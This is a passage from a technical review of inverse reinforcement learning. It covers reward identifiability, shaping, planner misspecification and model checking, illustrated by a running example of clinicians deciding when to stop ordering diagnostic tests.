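Some of this ambiguity remains even if the investigator knows exactly how the agent plans. Take any function $h$ of the state, set it to zero once the task is over, and change the reward to

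$$r_h(s,u) = r(s,u) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s') \mid s,u] - h(s)$$

Over a whole trajectory, the $\gamma h(s_1)$ added at the first step cancels the $h(s_1)$ subtracted at the second, because the agent discounts the second step by $\gamma$. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only $-h(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy. The ranking of policies therefore doesn't change, and neither does the agent's behaviour. This is reward shaping, which Rawat and Rust trace to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues.

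The new reward can mean something very different from the old one. If $h$ is the optimal value in the diagnosis task, the ideal clinician's rewards become:

| Lead | Reward for testing | Reward for diagnosing the likelier condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −12.59 |
| 1 | 0 | −4.42 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 3 | −1.21 | 0 |

A clinician with these rewards wants a lead of three results and does not care whether the patient is ill. With the present test, she behaves exactly like the ideal clinician. If the hospital bought the test that is right 97% of the time, the ideal clinician would stop after one result, but this one would still wait for a lead of three. Rawat and Rust point out more generally that rewards equivalent in one environment can predict different behaviour in another.

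Economists found the same problem independently. Rawat and Rust give an example for an agent that chooses with some randomness. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, then the value of every state is the logarithm of the sum of those probabilities, which is $\log 1 = 0$. Looking ahead therefore makes no difference to the agent's choices, and it takes each action exactly as often as observed. This reward fits any record perfectly, but it amounts to assuming that people like doing whatever they do most.

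Counting the unknowns shows how much is missing. With four states and three actions, behaviour supplies eight free probabilities, two for each state. There are twelve rewards to find, so the investigator is four numbers short even if she knows the discount factor and how the world works. If she has to infer those as well, there are 49 unknowns. (Rawat and Rust at one point describe this as having more equations than unknowns, which is the wrong way round.)

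The usual way to supply the four missing numbers is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is known. Call it the anchor action, $a$. For an agent with a noise parameter of 1, $\log \pi(u \mid s) = Q(s,u) - V(s)$, where $Q$ is the value of an action and $V$ the value of the state. Writing out $Q$ for the anchor gives

$$V(s) = r(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$$

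Everything here except $V$ is known, and there is one equation for each state, so the investigator can solve for $V$. She can then calculate the value of each of the other actions from its probability, and subtract the discounted future value to get its reward. Rawat and Rust credit this result to Hotz and Miller (1993) and Kang and colleagues (2025).

They also warn that the anchor is "far from innocuous", and the diagnosis task shows why. Suppose the investigator anchors the model by setting the reward for a test at −1, based on its price, but the clinician's true reward is −2 because she also has to fill in a form. The model will fit her behaviour perfectly, but it will estimate that she values a correct diagnosis at 30 and a wrong one at −16, when the true figures are 10 and −36. An error of 1 in the anchor therefore makes her seem to mind misdiagnosis much less than she does. Her behaviour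 can't expose the error, because adding 1 to the reward for each test and 20 to the reward for every diagnosis raises the value of every situation by 20, since $1 + 0.95 \times 20 = 20$, and leaves her choices unchanged.

Some of the model's predictions are correct despite the mistake. If the hospital bought a more accurate test with the same price and delay, the model would correctly predict her new rule, because the two sets of rewards are equivalent for any accuracy. But if results came back at once, so that there was no discounting, the model would predict that she waits for a lead of three, when she would actually stop at two. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) for general results showing that an investigator can sometimes answer a "what if" question without knowing the rewards.

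Economists often fix the agent's beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This is a strong assumption. In the diagnosis task, it rules out mistaken beliefs as an explanation for Ames's early stopping, so the investigator would have to attribute it to her penalty or her impatience.

### Separating aims from mistakes

The problem becomes much worse when the planner is also unknown. In a 2015 essay, *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do in every possible situation. He argued that even then, nobody knows how to produce any reasonable account of what that person wants. The table reflects the person's mistakes as well as their aims, and anyone who wants to do better than copy the person has to separate the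 two. More data can't help, because the table already covers every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this worry is justified in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair, a planner $p$ and a reward $R$, and call the pair compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every reward there is a compatible planner. The one-line proof takes $p$ to be the planner that outputs $\pi$ for every reward. A planner that always stops at a lead of two explains Ames's charts equally well whether she hates wrong diagnoses, doesn't care about them or enjoys them.

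Armstrong and Mindermann use a result on corrupted rewards by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how badly an assistant could serve such a person. Whatever the assistant does, some reward that it can't rule out makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

A natural reply is that the planner in the proof is silly and that a sensible investigator would prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann devote most of their paper to this reply. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any compatible pair contains enough information to generate the policy, by running the planner on the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy:

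- a planner that ignores its reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the signs of those rewards reversed.

A preference for simplicity favours these explanations, or at least doesn't exclude them, because each can be written as the policy plus a few short instructions. The same is true of an explanation that reverses both the goal and the planner. A planner that minimises the negative of a reward behaves identically to one that maximises the reward, and its program needs only a couple of extra minus signs. By this measure, a clinician who wants her patients to get well is about as simple as one who wants to misdiagnose them but always chooses the action that least serves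 that aim.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because a full account of human bias would need so much detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the account would have to say by how much and why. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational. The conjecture is plausible, but even if the right pair were among the simplest, its mirror image would be too, so simplicity alone still couldn't identify the right pair.

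### Preferences that reverse

Reward shaping is fairly harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because every reward in the equivalent set has the same best policy. But this depends on a constant discount factor, since the terms in $h$ cancel only because the agent multiplies by the same $\gamma$ at every step. Psychologists have found that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$.

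Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying the membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16 and enjoying the results is worth 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with $k = 1$, the whole plan is initially worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so the agent buys the membership. After that, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so the agent doesn't exercise, a kind of reversal that only exponential discounting rules out.

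It is then unclear which policy is best for the agent, the one it preferred before it bought the membership or the one it prefers afterwards. Skalse and Abate define three models of how such an agent might behave and prove that, in general, its behaviour doesn't determine the reward well enough to identify the correct optimal policy. For example, suppose one person never buys the membership because she foresees that she won't exercise, and another never buys it because exercising is worth −40 to him. Both stay at home. A friend who locked her into exercising would be doing what she now wants, but doing the same to him would make him worse off.

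### Demonstrators with a known shortfall

An investigator could assume a limit on how badly the agent performs instead of modelling the planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several demonstrators at once. For each one, the investigator chooses a bound $\varepsilon$ on how far its return falls short of the best possible return. She then keeps every reward under which every demonstrator stays within its bound.

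In the diagnosis task, suppose the investigator knows the accuracy and the discount factor and declares a shortfall of 0.32, the amount the ideal clinician loses by stopping at two. Penalties from about 8.7 to 36 then fit the charts. If she declares no shortfall, the range narrows to 10.8 to 31.9, as in the table above, and excludes the true penalty for Ames. If she declares 0.2, the range ends at about 34.5 and still excludes it. The method works only if the declared numbers are large enough, an assumption that Kim and colleagues state explicitly.

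Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues scale the rewards to add up to 1 and prove that a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if its declared shortfall is less than p/n, where p is the share of its time spent on new state–action pairs and n is the number of pairs already seen. If earlier demonstrators covered 20 pairs and the new one spends 30% of its time on other pairs, a declared shortfall below 0.3/20 = 0.015 guarantees that the set shrinks.

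Kim and colleagues also bound the error that remains. It is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the optimal behaviour and their declared shortfalls are small. It can also be small when nobody is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators cover enough of the possible behaviours and fall short by nearly as much as the investigator declared. But no demonstrator can exclude a reward that values every action equally, because nobody falls short under it. Kim and colleagues therefore need further criteria to choose a reward that separates good behaviour from bad.

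### Changing the conditions

Observing an agent in several environments removes much of the ambiguity about its rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Amin and Singh (2016) distinguished two sources of this ambiguity. The first is that adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. This is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. The second disappears if the investigator can observe optimal behaviour under every possible set of transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust cite a less demanding result by Cao and colleagues (2021), in which two sufficiently different environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

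Ames, Cole and Drew show what this can achieve. Suppose a new machine gives results at once, so that nobody discounts anything, and the hospital varies the price of a test. Each clinician settles for a smaller lead as the price rises:

| Clinician | Price at which the required lead falls from three to two | Price at which it falls from two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Ames | 1.05 | 3.35 |
| Cole | 1.03 | 2.19 |
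| Drew | 1.28 | 2.72 |

The first price hardly separates Ames from Cole. An investigator who saw only that price and assumed that Ames knew the test's accuracy would put her penalty at about 28. The second price distinguishes her, because the ratio of the two prices depends only on how accurate the clinician thinks the test is, and it is 3.2 for Ames and 2.1 for the other two. The level of the prices then shows that Cole minds mistakes less than Drew does. Since Drew behaves ideally when results are immediate, her early stopping with the slower test must come from impatience.

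All of this assumes that the clinicians optimise, that they feel the full price, and that nothing else about them changes when the price does. The investigator could learn nothing from a clinician who stopped at two at every price. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that observing an agent in new environments may not help when its planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores its reward can reproduce any behaviour in all of them.

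### Known rewards and other evidence

If the investigator knows what the agent is pursuing on some tasks, she can learn how it plans there and use that knowledge on other tasks. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate a biased agent's planning on tasks with known rewards, then held the network fixed and inferred the rewards on other tasks. A second version used no known rewards and instead assumed that the agent was close to rational. The results were mixed. Learning the planner could beat assuming the wrong one, but the network approximated exact planning so poorly that the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning. Jarrett and colleagues object that such a planner also isn't interpretable.

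Professional tennis is a more natural case. In a study described by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With this reward and some restrictions on the form of servers' beliefs, they could infer how servers think the direction of a serve affects their chances. A hospital could do something similar by paying clinicians for their decisions on simulated patients, but it would have to assume that they plan the same way for real patients.

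Asking people what they believe is more direct. The economist Charles Manski argued for this in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) because many combinations of preferences and expectations can explain the same choices. After two positive results, Ames would put the chance of illness at 94%, and Cole and Drew would say 84%. Someone who believed the test was only 55% accurate would say 60%. If the clinicians answer honestly and act on the beliefs they report, this one question would show what each of them believes, which no number of charts could. But a clinician might well give the textbook figure and then act on a hunch.

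Response times are another kind of evidence, because people tend to decide more slowly when two options are nearly equal in value. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) showed that response times can reveal which option a person prefers without assumptions about the distribution of the noise in their choices. In the diagnosis task, the gap in value between the two options is 16 times as large at a lead of one as at a lead of two for Drew, but only about 8.5 times as large for both Ames and Cole. Drew's hesitation at a lead of two might therefore stand out, but the ratio would not distinguish Ames from Cole.

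One could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand against an opponent who is acting very confidently. She may want to win the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want him to win it and be judging by his confidence. Either would explain the call, but if Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from his behaviour. Even then, as they admit, someone would have to establish that a variable named something like "cards" represents the cards. This is much harder to do with a human brain.

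### Reporting what stays ambiguous

Without further evidence, the investigator can report all the explanations that fit the behaviour. Jarrett and colleagues recommend Bayesian inference for this, but the relative probabilities it gives to explanations that fit equally well come entirely from the prior.

Suppose the investigator assumes an accuracy of 70% and a discount factor of 0.95. Every penalty from 10.8 to 31.9 then predicts the charts equally well. Her posterior mean will be 21.3 if her prior is uniform in the penalty, and 19.5 if it is uniform in the logarithm of the penalty. Adding more charts will not change either figure. A reader who sees only the mean could easily mistake it for a finding from the charts, so the investigator should show the prior next to the posterior.

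When the planner is also unknown, Bayesian inference of the reward needs a prior over planners as well as over rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the probability of the behaviour given a reward is an average over planners, weighted by how likely each planner is.

### What fixing the standard achieves

Jarrett and colleagues answer the impossibility result by fixing, or "clamping", the normative parameters. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof depends on the freedom to choose any planner, including one that ignores its reward. Fixing one family of planners and one reward removes that freedom and leaves only a few numbers to estimate, whose effect on behaviour is known. These may well be identifiable, as they were for the simulated agents with some randomness in their choices.

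A critic can reply that this moves the difficulty into the clamped values. With the penalty clamped at 36 and the discount factor at 0.95, the model attributes all three clinicians' early stopping to misjudging the test, but that is the cause only for Ames. The explanation therefore depends on which parameters are clamped, and the charts provide no basis for that choice.

Jarrett and colleagues claim that the fitted parameters are only an "as-if" description, which is a fair defence if the aim is to summarise or compare behaviour. For example, it is useful to know that Cole stops as early as someone who thinks the test is at least 74% accurate. But the defence fails once the hospital uses the description to choose a remedy and sends Cole on a course about test accuracy.

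The objection is weaker when independent evidence supports the clamped values. A figure for the harm of a wrong diagnosis can come from patient outcomes, which are the kind of outside information that the impossibility theorem shows to be necessary. Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude that some "normative assumptions" are unavoidable. The other clamped values in the bounded-rationality model are harder to defend with such evidence. Jarrett and colleagues chose uniform defaults for actions and beliefs for simplicity, but the estimated flexibility and adaptivity have meaning only relative to those defaults.

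An investigator can also check how much the conclusion depends on the exact values. With a discount factor of 0.95, any penalty above 31.9 implies that a clinician who always stops at two has misjudged the test. The hospital's doctors can therefore agree that the clinician has misjudged it even if they disagree about whether the right penalty is 35 or 45.

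## What happens when the assumed family of planners is wrong?

More evidence can resolve an ambiguity if one of the candidate explanations is true. A model family is misspecified when it doesn't contain the process that produced the data. One setting may still fit the charts best, and a longer record will make the estimate of that setting more precise, but it won't describe how the agent actually decides.

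*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A is better for patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for patients with high blood pressure. The doctors measure each patient's blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the charts omit the reading. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, so the charts show A for 25% and B for 75%, with no visible reason for the difference. Someone using ordinary reward inference would conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes.

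Suppose the right treatment is worth 1 more than the wrong one, and the investigator fits a Boltzmann rule that assumes B is worth 1 more than A for every patient. The best-fitting noise parameter is $\alpha = 1/\log 3$, or 0.91, and with 10,000 patients the 95% interval would run from about 0.87 to 0.95. These doctors never make a mistake, but the estimate makes them look careless, and the narrow interval makes that finding look precise. For equally perfect doctors in a town where 40% of patients have low pressure, the estimate would be 2.47.

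### Where the error goes

Noise was the only free parameter in that fit, so the missing measurement distorted the noise estimate. If the investigator had fixed the noise at 1 and left the rewards free, they would have estimated from the same charts that B had an advantage of 1.1 over A. In Jarrett and colleagues' simulation, reward learning could likewise adjust only the reward, so two different limitations appeared as the same weak concern about misdiagnosis.

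A change in the agent can also look like noise. Suppose Ames always stops at a lead of two until she takes a statistics course halfway through the record, and from then on waits for a lead of three. Fitting one fixed policy to the whole record would give her about a 39% chance of stopping at a lead of two, though her choice there was never random. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier models of suboptimal people assume a fixed policy, and instead studies a demonstrator who is still learning.

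Assuming the wrong planner can make short-sightedness look like a preference. In a simulation from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person on a grid looks only a few steps ahead and walks to the nearby reward at the bottom, because the larger one at the top is beyond that range. A Boltzmann model assumes that the person has considered both, so the choice implies that the reward at the bottom can't be much smaller. Across random decision problems and a simulated driving task, assuming the wrong kind of person hurt reward inference far more than any difference between the kinds of irrationality did.

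### Which errors leave the reward intact

A wrong planner doesn't always lead to a wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors are harmless for the three standard planners. They suppose that the agent turns its true reward $R^*$ into a policy by some process $g$, while the investigator assumes a process $f$. With unlimited data, the investigator ends up with a reward $R$ that satisfies

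$$f(R) = g(R^*)$$

They then ask whether $R$ and $R^*$ rank all policies in the same order or, less strictly, whether the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

| Assumed planner | When the optimal policies come out right | When the whole ranking comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the assumption is correct | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann | The agent takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | The agent is Boltzmann-rational with any amount of noise |
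| Maximum entropy | A condition with no simple description | The agent fits the model with any weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann planner is the most robust of the three to misspecification, but its condition, that the agent takes the better action more often, is easier to violate than it looks. At a lead of two, the clinician with a decision cost of $\alpha = 0.5$ orders another test only 23% of the time, even though testing is the better choice. A Boltzmann model fitted to her charts would wrongly infer that her reward favours the action she takes more often.

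All of this assumes that the investigator knows the discount factor and how the environment responds to the agent's actions. Skalse and Abate proved that, for each of the three planners, an error in either can lead the investigator to infer a reward with different optimal policies. They thought a nearly correct discount factor would probably give a nearly correct reward, but left the question open.

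A second paper, Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in reverse. It proves that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same holds for errors about how the world responds to actions, without that exception.

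A reward inferred with the wrong discount factor can reproduce a customer's choices but predict the opposite choice when combined with the correct one. For example, a customer with a discount factor of 0.95 is choosing between 100 now and 105.5 one step later. He values the later reward at 100.2, so he slightly prefers to wait. An investigator who assumes a discount factor of 0.96 can reproduce this choice by inferring a later reward of 104.4. But if that inferred reward is then combined with the correct discount factor, the later option is worth only 99.2, and the customer appears to prefer the money now. A more accurate assumption makes this reversal less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the investigator had assumed 0.951, it would still occur for true later rewards between about 105.26 and 105.37.

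Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the policy. They proved that if behaviour varies continuously with the reward, two nearly identical policies can come from nearly opposite rewards. Suppose an agent with a noise parameter of 1 values one action 0.01 more than another. It picks that action 50.25% of the time, while an agent with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. With a thousand charts, sampling error could easily make one agent look like the other.

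Under the theorem, this is the largest possible reversal because the distance ignores how strong a preference is. In practice, an almost indifferent agent's preference may matter little. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that prior knowledge can rule out some of the damaging cases. For example, if the agent can get a reward from only one kind of event, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. The theorems therefore show that a small error can do great harm, but not how often it does.

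### Small errors and large ones

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) is more optimistic, although it also begins with a negative result. The paper proves that, for any problem with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of the person, the true model could be arbitrarily close to the assumed one in Kullback–Leibler divergence and the squared error in the inferred reward could still be more than half the largest possible. This can happen even when each recorded action is the true person's most likely action.

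The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions and almost nowhere else. For example, the person becomes likely to steer at exactly 12.37 degrees, the angle in the data, but remains unlikely to steer at 12.36 or 12.38. Hong and colleagues reasonably doubt that people behave like this.

Their good news requires strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has already made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. If both the person and the model have this property with a constant $c$, and the data would identify the reward under the true model, then

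$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})\big]$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the true reward parameters, $\theta$ holds the inferred ones and the average on the right runs over the situations the person encounters. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so work on better human models pays off. In simulated grid worlds and a lunar landing game, including one bias derived from real players, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

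The strength of the bound depends on $c$. For a Boltzmann choice between two actions with a noise parameter of 1, $c$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ over the rewards under consideration, where $p$ is the probability of the better action. If $p$ can be as high as 90%, $c$ is 0.09 and the factor $2/c$ is about 22, but if $p$ can reach 99%, the factor is about 200. The bound is therefore weak for agents like Ames, who rarely vary their choices.

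Skalse and Abate also object that several rewards fit equally well in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues leave it largely open when log-concavity holds, though they give a simple navigation problem where it fails. The distance Hong and colleagues use to compare rewards can also mislead, since a very small reward and its negative are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. Both groups agree that a small error can be disastrous. Hong and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, and their experiments give some support for that, but only for the biases they tested.

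### A driver who doesn't notice the ice

Some planning limitations are hard to fit even with several free parameters. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, modelled drivers who plan with only some of the surrounding objects in mind. They started from value-guided construal, a theory of attention by Ho and colleagues (2022). A construal $C$ is the set of objects that a driver takes into account, and the driver follows the policy $\pi_C$ that would be best if there were no others. Noticing an object is worthwhile if it improves the plan by more than the attention penalty, which is 1 per object.

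Banerjee and colleagues gave drivers a bias $\lambda_i$ towards or against noticing each type of object. At the start of a trip the driver adopts a construal with probability

$$P_\lambda(C) \propto \exp\Big(V(\pi_C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C)\Big)$$

where $V(\pi_C)$ is the expected return of $\pi_C$ in the real scene, $|C|$ is the number of objects in the construal and $n_i(C)$ is the number of type $i$. If noticing a patch of ice would raise the return by 5, an unbiased driver notices it 98% of the time. A driver with a bias of −10 misses it on more than 99% of trips, but would still notice a patch that put 40 at stake. A driver with a bias of −100 would miss both.

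The inverse planner doesn't know which construal the driver had, so it considers them all. It chooses the biases that make the recorded states and actions most probable:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_\lambda \sum_C P_\lambda(C) \prod_t \pi_C(u_t \mid s_t)$$

The experimenters tested it in a small simulated world where a car crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 100 points. Each move loses 1 or 2 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Ice has no penalty of its own, but with probability 0.4 it makes the car slip sideways, perhaps into something else.

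To test whether reward inference could cope with inattention, the experimenters recorded 100 trips by a driver with a bias of −10 for noticing ice and 10 for noticing cones. They then fitted a model of a driver who sees everything to these trips. They gave the model the correct rewards for the goal, the cones and the parked cars, and fitted the noise in its choices, a rate of completely random actions, its discount factor, an extra reward for driving on ice and a separate bonus for ice between cones.

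Even so, the fitted driver was noisier than the original and sometimes didn't reach the goal. The original drove over two patches between the cones about equally often, but the fitted driver drove over the first and largely avoided the second. The extra reward was probably a poor substitute for inattention because a driver rewarded for crossing ice still knows it is slippery and plans for that, while an inattentive driver plans as if the road were dry.

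This result shows that reward inference can fail, but not how often, because the experimenters looked for a scene where it would. They also allowed only a few kinds of reward. Skalse and Abate's analysis implies that a Boltzmann planner with a separate reward for every action in every square could match any policy that gives each action a nonzero probability. It could therefore reproduce how often the driver takes each action in each square, though the list of rewards would be about as long as the record of the driver's actions. It would still not capture that a driver keeps one construal for the whole trip, so overlooking a patch early makes some later choices more likely.

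Banerjee and colleagues next tested whether their method could recover biases they had set. They simulated 1,000 drivers with biases between −50 and 50, each making 125 trips over 25 scenes. The estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars. A driver who overlooks a parked car can lose 100 through damage as well as the 100 for reaching the goal, so even a driver with a bias of −50 will usually notice one. Behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of a tendency to overlook something when overlooking it is more dangerous.

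The last test used ten scenes of recorded real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, while a neural network trained in simulation drove the car under study. To limit the computation, each construal contained just one other vehicle. On a motorway, the network drove almost as well as usual when shown only the vehicle it had to overtake, but it crashed when shown only one behind it. The biases now concerned another vehicle's direction from the car, its heading and whether it was closing in. The method reliably recovered these biases for 215 simulated drivers from 80 nine-second trips each, or about 12 minutes of driving.

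No human drove in any of these experiments, and the experimenters generated the drivers in the recovery tests from the same model they fitted. Banerjee and colleagues list tests on people as a next step. They assume that the reward is known and that attention doesn't shift during a trip, but a real driver who skids on the first patch will probably look out for the second.

### What "as if" can and cannot excuse

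Jarrett and colleagues defend their "as-if" reading of the parameters by arguing that the investigator actively specifies the planner's structure to suit a question, rather than passively assuming it.

That is a good defence of a summary. In the blood-pressure example, $\alpha = 0.91$ correctly represents doctors giving B to three patients in four, once readers know how the investigator fixed the values. It would also be a fair basis for comparing how much two hospitals vary their treatment.

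The defence that the parameters are only meant "as if" doesn't extend to predictions about an intervention. According to the fitted model, B is worth 1 more than A for everyone and a quarter of patients get A, so an order to give everyone B would gain 0.25 per patient. In fact the order would deprive every patient with low blood pressure of the right treatment and lose 0.25 per patient, even though the model reproduced the old treatment rates perfectly.

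A more cautious investigator could predict a range of outcomes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes this approach to AI systems. It assumes that an agent's behaviour only partly reveals its picture of the world, and examines which actions remain possible after a shift or an intervention. In the example, the range would run from a gain to a loss until somebody found out why the doctors sometimes chose A.

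The "as if" defence also does not justify an accusation of bias. Suppose 25% of men and 40% of women have low blood pressure. The same perfect doctors would then have a fitted $\alpha$ of 0.91 for men and 2.47 for women, and someone could report that they decide much more carelessly about women. The figures are correct as a summary, but the accusation is false because every woman received the right treatment.

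This matters because Jarrett and colleagues recommend their method for auditing human decisions. They use it to compare how optimistic clinicians appear to be about different groups of dementia patients, including women, and observe that the differences agree with medical knowledge about risk. To call such a difference a bias, an auditor would have to show that the clinicians had no unrecorded reason for it.

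### Checking a fitted model

Several checks can show that the assumed family is wrong, and the blood-pressure example illustrates what each might miss. Suppose every patient makes three visits, always with the same blood pressure, and the doctor chooses a treatment each time.

The investigator can start by testing her model on charts she kept out of the fit and comparing its accuracy with that of a black-box model. Her model predicts about 75% of the choices correctly. A black box given only the current visit can't do better, so that comparison would reassure her. If it is also given the patient's earlier treatments, it predicts every later visit correctly and scores about 92% overall, which shows that her model lacks something. If each patient makes only one visit, no black box could reveal the problem.

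*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two families of planners by how well they predict held-out human data. In one task, 52 people guided a pedestrian across a simulated road, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated motorway. The standard planner looks ahead without limit. The alternative mixes policies with different planning depths, and the mix depends on the situation. It raised the share of correct predictions from 54.9% to 64.7% in the crossing task and from 62.9% to 71.8% in the driving task. A mixture might predict better only because it is more flexible, so Kim and colleagues also tested models that used a single depth or switched between policies without inferring a reward. Measures of planning depth were also correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsivity. This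 correlation is valuable evidence because the self-reports are separate from the choices the model was fitted to.

Simulating new charts from the fitted model often reveals more than a score does. In the blood-pressure example, the simulated doctors give A on 25% of visits, as the real ones do. But 56% of the simulated patients switch treatment at least once in three visits, and no real patient does. Comparing only the averages would not show this difference. By looking at whole trips, Banerjee and colleagues noticed that their fitted driver avoided the second patch of ice.

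Recovering known settings from simulated agents can't show that the assumed family is wrong, because the agents were simulated from that family. The method will recover 0.91 from data simulated with $\alpha = 0.91$. Simulating agents from a rival family is more useful. If the investigator generated charts from doctors who decide perfectly but act on a reason the charts don't record, and her method again returned 0.91, she would know that this value need not mean carelessness.

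She can also fit the rival model directly. With a hidden factor for each patient, it predicts that 75% of patients receive B three times, which matches the data, whereas the noise model predicts 42%. With only one visit per patient, the two models would fit equally well. Even the better-fitting model may be a poor one if all the models she tried are poor. *More Than Irrational* (2025), for example, attributes irrational behaviour to imperfect memory. A driver who forgets about the ice may be hard to tell from one who never noticed it, and an investigator who tried only one of these models would not learn that the other might fit as well. The paper also says that its memory model is probably too simple for realistically sophisticated agents.

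Finally, she can vary the values she clamped. If she sets the advantage of the right treatment at 2 instead of 1, $\alpha$ doubles to 1.82, but no positive advantage brings it to zero. The doctors look careless throughout because changing the numbers doesn't change the structure of the model. The check can also mislead her if she looks only at the size of the estimate. In the customer example, raising the assumed discount factor from 0.95 to 0.96 changed the inferred reward by about 1%, which was enough to reverse his apparent preference. She should therefore check whether the conclusion she means to publish holds under each set of values.

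Benac and colleagues offer a way to measure how much might be missing from the record. They assume that the doctors are nearly optimal and look for the smallest unrecorded factors that would make their choices appear so:

$$\min_{z,\,r}\; \sum_n \|z_n\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{n,t} \text{mismatch}\big(u_{nt},\, \pi_r(z_n, x_{nt})\big) \le \zeta$$

Here $z_n$ adjusts the reward $r$ for patient $n$, and $\zeta$ is how much mismatch between recorded and optimal actions the investigator will accept. In practice they first fit a common reward with no adjustments, then hold it fixed so that the adjustments explain only what the recorded observations can't. Each adjustment counts once per patient, however many decisions it affects. In their experiments, the adjustments grew as more relevant information was removed, and removing unimportant information made little difference.

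The method can't recover the blood pressures. Nor can it show that the doctors had a good reason, since a doctor who gave A to every fourth patient out of habit, and kept to it on later visits, would produce the same charts. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between the two explanations depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors more.

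## What structure lets people reason about an expert's choices?

A model can pass every test of fit and still be useless to the people who have to act on it, so Jarrett and colleagues ask that a model meant for understanding be "amenable to human reasoning". They don't define the phrase, but their discussion and the case of Ames suggest six properties that an investigator can check.

### Six properties, and two models that lack them

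Suppose the investigator has three models of Ames, who thinks the diagnostic test is right 80% of the time when it is actually right 70% of the time. The first is a planner with a fixed reward and a free parameter for how accurate she believes the test is, which the investigator has narrowed to 80% by asking her. The second is a neural network that predicts her next action from the chart so far. The third is a table of rewards, inferred by assuming that she knows the test's true accuracy and makes the best choices.

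| Property | Planner with a believed accuracy | Neural network | Table of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few states, which practitioners already name | Ill and healthy | Unnamed numbers | Ill and healthy |
| Beliefs separate from actions | Yes | No | No, since it assumes correct beliefs |
| Parameters with a zero point and a direction | Zero error is correct, and a positive error means too much trust in the test | No | No, since the zero is arbitrary |
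| One parameter for each question | Believed accuracy, for "Does she overrate the test?" | No | No, since the penalty absorbs every kind of fault |
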